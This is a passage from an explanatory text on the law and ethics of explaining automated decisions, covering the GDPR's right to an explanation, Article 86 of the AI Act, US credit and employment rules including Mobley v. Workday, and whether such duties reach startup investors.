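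An applicant needs to see what the system recorded about her in order to contest a mistake. Suppose a first-time founder with a growing company writes long answers. The toy screener should give her a score of 2 and an interview, but the software misreads her revenue figures and records no growth, so she scores 0. She would spot the error at once if the firm showed her the three facts it used. She also needs to know whether a correction would change the result. If her company had no growth and the software had instead missed an earlier startup of hers, correcting the record would leave her score at 0.

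A decision must also be contestable, meaning that the person it affects can challenge it and have it reviewed by someone with the power to change it. A good explanation is of little use to a founder who can only send her objection to an address that nobody reads.

To know what to change, she needs a counterfactual explanation that involves something she can change in time. For a first-time founder with short answers and no growth, the only single change that would bring an interview is having founded an earlier startup, which she cannot do before the next deadline. It would be more useful to tell her that she would get an interview if her company grew and she also wrote longer answers, but a search for the smallest change would not report this.

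Checking for an unlawful ground is harder, because an explanation can mention only lawful factors even when an unlawful one changed the decision. This happened when Arcuschin and colleagues varied the religion of loan applicants. Finding such an influence requires comparing decisions across many applicants. A rejected person can rarely do this from outside, so the firm, an auditor, a regulator or a court has to do it.

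### The right to an explanation in Europe

The main European judgment on automated scoring arose after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given some socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. Neither explained the refusal, and the company said that trade secrecy protected the rest.

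When a Vienna court asked what CK was entitled to, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot satisfy the law by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It also cannot refuse to explain because the calculation is complicated. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far changes to the personal data would have changed the result.

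This helps a deployer that cannot state its system's rule, because it can rerun the system on altered data. But the word "actually" sets a demanding standard, in effect requiring the explanation to be faithful. A language model's fluent account of its own decision would not meet that standard just by sounding sensible. CK's case shows why faithfulness matters, because the Vienna court saw clear signs that what the company had told her was untrue.

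It is less clear how CK could check the next explanation. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of the scores the formula produced in the six months before and after hers. With that list she could have tested whether the company applied the formula consistently. The CJEU did not adopt the proposal. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A country's law cannot let trade secrecy override the right to an explanation as a general rule, as Austria's did.

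The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. A summer 2026 briefing by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, reports that negotiations on them were still under way.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, gives the wording. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

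The consumer organisation BEUC had campaigned for this right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing why a company made it. An article from AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and remains secondary to the GDPR. Article 86 does apply only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. But it seems to add something to existing law when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, since it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

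The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and an Austrian consumer manual, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave that date for Article 86. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which now apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, so the right has formally been in force since August 2026.

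But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, as the contents list on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page shows. A refused applicant could argue that the right is in force, and the deployer could reply that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet. Under another amended provision, if a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the Act binds its suppliers and users only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. On this wording, Article 86 may do little for anyone before December 2027, and a lender that keeps an old system unchanged might avoid it for longer.

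### Lenders and employers in the United States

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that American fair credit laws require lenders to disclose something about why they refused a loan. In employment and housing, the law forbids decisions based on characteristics such as ethnicity, gender, age and disability, but does not require decision-makers to disclose their criteria.

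Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give an applicant who is refused credit the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Citing internal policies or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The rule has no exception for a lender whose model is too complex to explain.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways for a lender to find the reasons behind an applicant's credit score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same applicant.

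| Comparison group | Average for income | Her shortfall | Average for address | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 25 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| All applicants | 15 | 5 | 28 | 8 |

Her main shortcoming is income by one method and time at her address by the other. Shapley values likewise depend on the choice of baseline. The first two methods also assume a scorecard on which each factor earns its own points. A lender with a model like the toy screener, which does not score factors separately, would need some form of feature attribution to produce its reasons.

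The notice does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so listing "length of residence" is enough. That may alert her to a wrong address on file, but she learns little from it about what to change and cannot tell whether the model used her address as a proxy for race.

#### Mobley v. Workday

A job applicant who suspects discrimination may have to sue without ever being told why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and been rejected every time. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application.

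Workday argued that the discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was not the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting candidates. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. She let the claim of disparate impact proceed, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

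Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminate or whether the company was in fact the employers' agent. A court can also withdraw this kind of permission after seeing more evidence.

The applicants can bring a disparate impact claim without knowing the tools' decision rules. They can try to prove it by comparing how often the tools rejected older and younger people, though they need data from Workday or its customers. A court could therefore decide whether the ground for rejection was lawful without Mobley learning why any one of his applications was rejected. If the agent theory holds, a company that supplies a screening tool to thousands of employers could be directly liable for the tool's effects, which would give it a stronger reason to test the tool.

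### Opacity as a choice

All these rules specify what a deployer must say about the system it has. Cofone and Strandburg ask why the deployer has a system that is hard to explain. They treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which the principal has an interest in a task and the agent carries it out and knows more about how it is done. In their account, the public is the principal, and lenders, employers and government agencies are its agents because the law requires them to serve public aims such as non-discrimination.

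Such an agent can let the public down both in designing the system and in answering questions about it. In design, it may choose a cheap proxy whose mistakes mostly hurt other people, or work hardest to avoid the mistakes that attract blame. A court system, for example, may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining one who would not have. When someone asks about the system, disclosure exposes the agent to lawsuits and embarrassment while most of the benefits go to others, so the agent will tend to exaggerate the reasons for secrecy.

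Cofone and Strandburg accept that some models are hard for anyone to understand, but they note that the deployer decides whether to use one, and may do so even when a readable model could do the task nearly as well. A deployer that uses an opaque model can still disclose the training data, the objective and the error rates. Their example is a screening tool that Amazon trained on its own past hiring, which had favoured men, and the tool also disadvantaged women. Automation had moved human discretion over hiring to the people who chose the data.

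The argument shows that deployers have a motive for opacity, but not that this motive explains any particular choice. An investor might use a language model simply because applications are written in prose. Deployers also have three respectable reasons to resist disclosure or keep an opaque model.

Applicants who know the rule may game it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this is a serious risk only if the system uses imperfect proxies and the disclosure concerns something that people can change, and would find worth changing, without becoming better candidates. In the toy screener, answer length meets all these conditions. Growth does not, because a founder who makes her company grow has become a better candidate, although she could still invent the figures. Experience does not either, because nobody can gain the experience of an earlier startup in time. The investor could therefore tell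 applicants about growth and experience, and describe the effect of answer length only to an auditor. But then the founders hurt by that effect would not learn about it, even though it is the part of the rule that most deserves a challenge.

Without trade secrecy, a company may not invest in a good system, because rivals could copy it. Ordinarily a rival can buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long the secret lasts. Rivals cannot do this with a screener, because each of its thousands of applicants sees only one decision. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that secrecy protects such systems for longer than the investment in them justifies, especially when the deployer's data was a cheap by-product of its business. They see no case for secrecy when a government builds a system itself, and only a weak one when it pays a supplier for a custom design, since the price already covers the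 development.

Cofone and Strandburg say that the accuracy lost by choosing an explainable model varies and may often be small. The loss is not always small, since opaque models outperformed readable ones in the pneumonia project and on the benchmark of founders' careers. A lender or hospital that gave up such a gain in accuracy would make more mistakes about the people it owes reasons to. The fair demand is for evidence that the opaque model is more accurate, which is close to the weaker of Rudin's two proposed rules.

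Cofone and Strandburg propose that deployers disclose how often their systems err for each group, since this would neither help people game the system nor reveal its design. A large disparity between groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the deployer could rebut. But a lender cannot fully measure its error rates, because it cannot tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid (the problem of selective labels). It can still report how many people it refused in each group, which Cofone and Strandburg would also use.

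### Whether any of these duties reach an investor

Y Combinator gives no feedback to founders it does not interview, and most of the laws above probably do not require it to. Regulation B covers loans, including loans to businesses, but an investor that buys a share of a company is not lending to it. The regulation could apply to an investor that offered loans instead. Employment law does not cover founders either, because they are not applying to be the investor's employees. If a court accepts the agent theory in a final ruling in Mobley's case, it will do so because Workday's customers are employers.

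A more general American law forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a venture capital firm, the Fearless Fund, from running a grant contest for businesses owned by Black women, holding that the contest probably broke this law. The law requires proof of intentional discrimination, so showing that a network had learned a proxy for race without anyone's knowledge might not be enough. A rejected founder can sue under the law, but it doesn't require the firm to explain the rejection.

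The GDPR is the most likely source of such a right for a founder in Europe whose application the law covers. Much would depend on how the firm used its screener. The decision would be solely automated if the screener discarded applications before anyone read them, but not if it only reordered the pile and people read every application. In an earlier case on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as the decision when the company receiving it draws strongly on it, so a rejection might still be solely automated even if a person glanced at the low score first.

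The founder would also have to show that the rejection affected her significantly. CK's dispute was over €10 a month, and the founder could argue that losing a chance at $500,000 matters far more. The investor could reply that she had no claim to its money and could seek funding elsewhere. Both arguments are reasonable, and the judgment in CK's case does not settle which is right.

Article 86 would be harder to use. According to the National Law Review (2026), Annex III includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Choosing startups does not obviously fall under any of these, although a founder might argue that a three-month programme is education.

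The argument from the public's interest is also weaker for investors. Cofone and Strandburg base it on duties that the law imposes on private firms, and an investor has fewer of these duties than a lender. An investor also loses money when it passes over a good company, so it has its own reasons to look for mistakes. It has less reason to care about a bias that costs it nothing, for example when it can fill every place with good companies while rejecting equally good founders from one group.

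Even without a legal duty, an investor could send each rejected founder the facts its screener recorded about her. This would take little effort and reveal nothing about the rule, and it would let her correct a misread revenue figure. Telling her what to change would be riskier, because applicants would start to adapt to the advice. The investor could check for unlawful grounds privately, by swapping names on past applications and seeing whether the decisions change.

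The legal position depends more on how a system is used than on how it is designed. If a startup in Europe used Paxel scores to choose which programmers to hire, Annex III would cover that use because it falls under employment. From December 2027, a rejected programmer might then be able to demand an explanation, which a rejected founder could not do.
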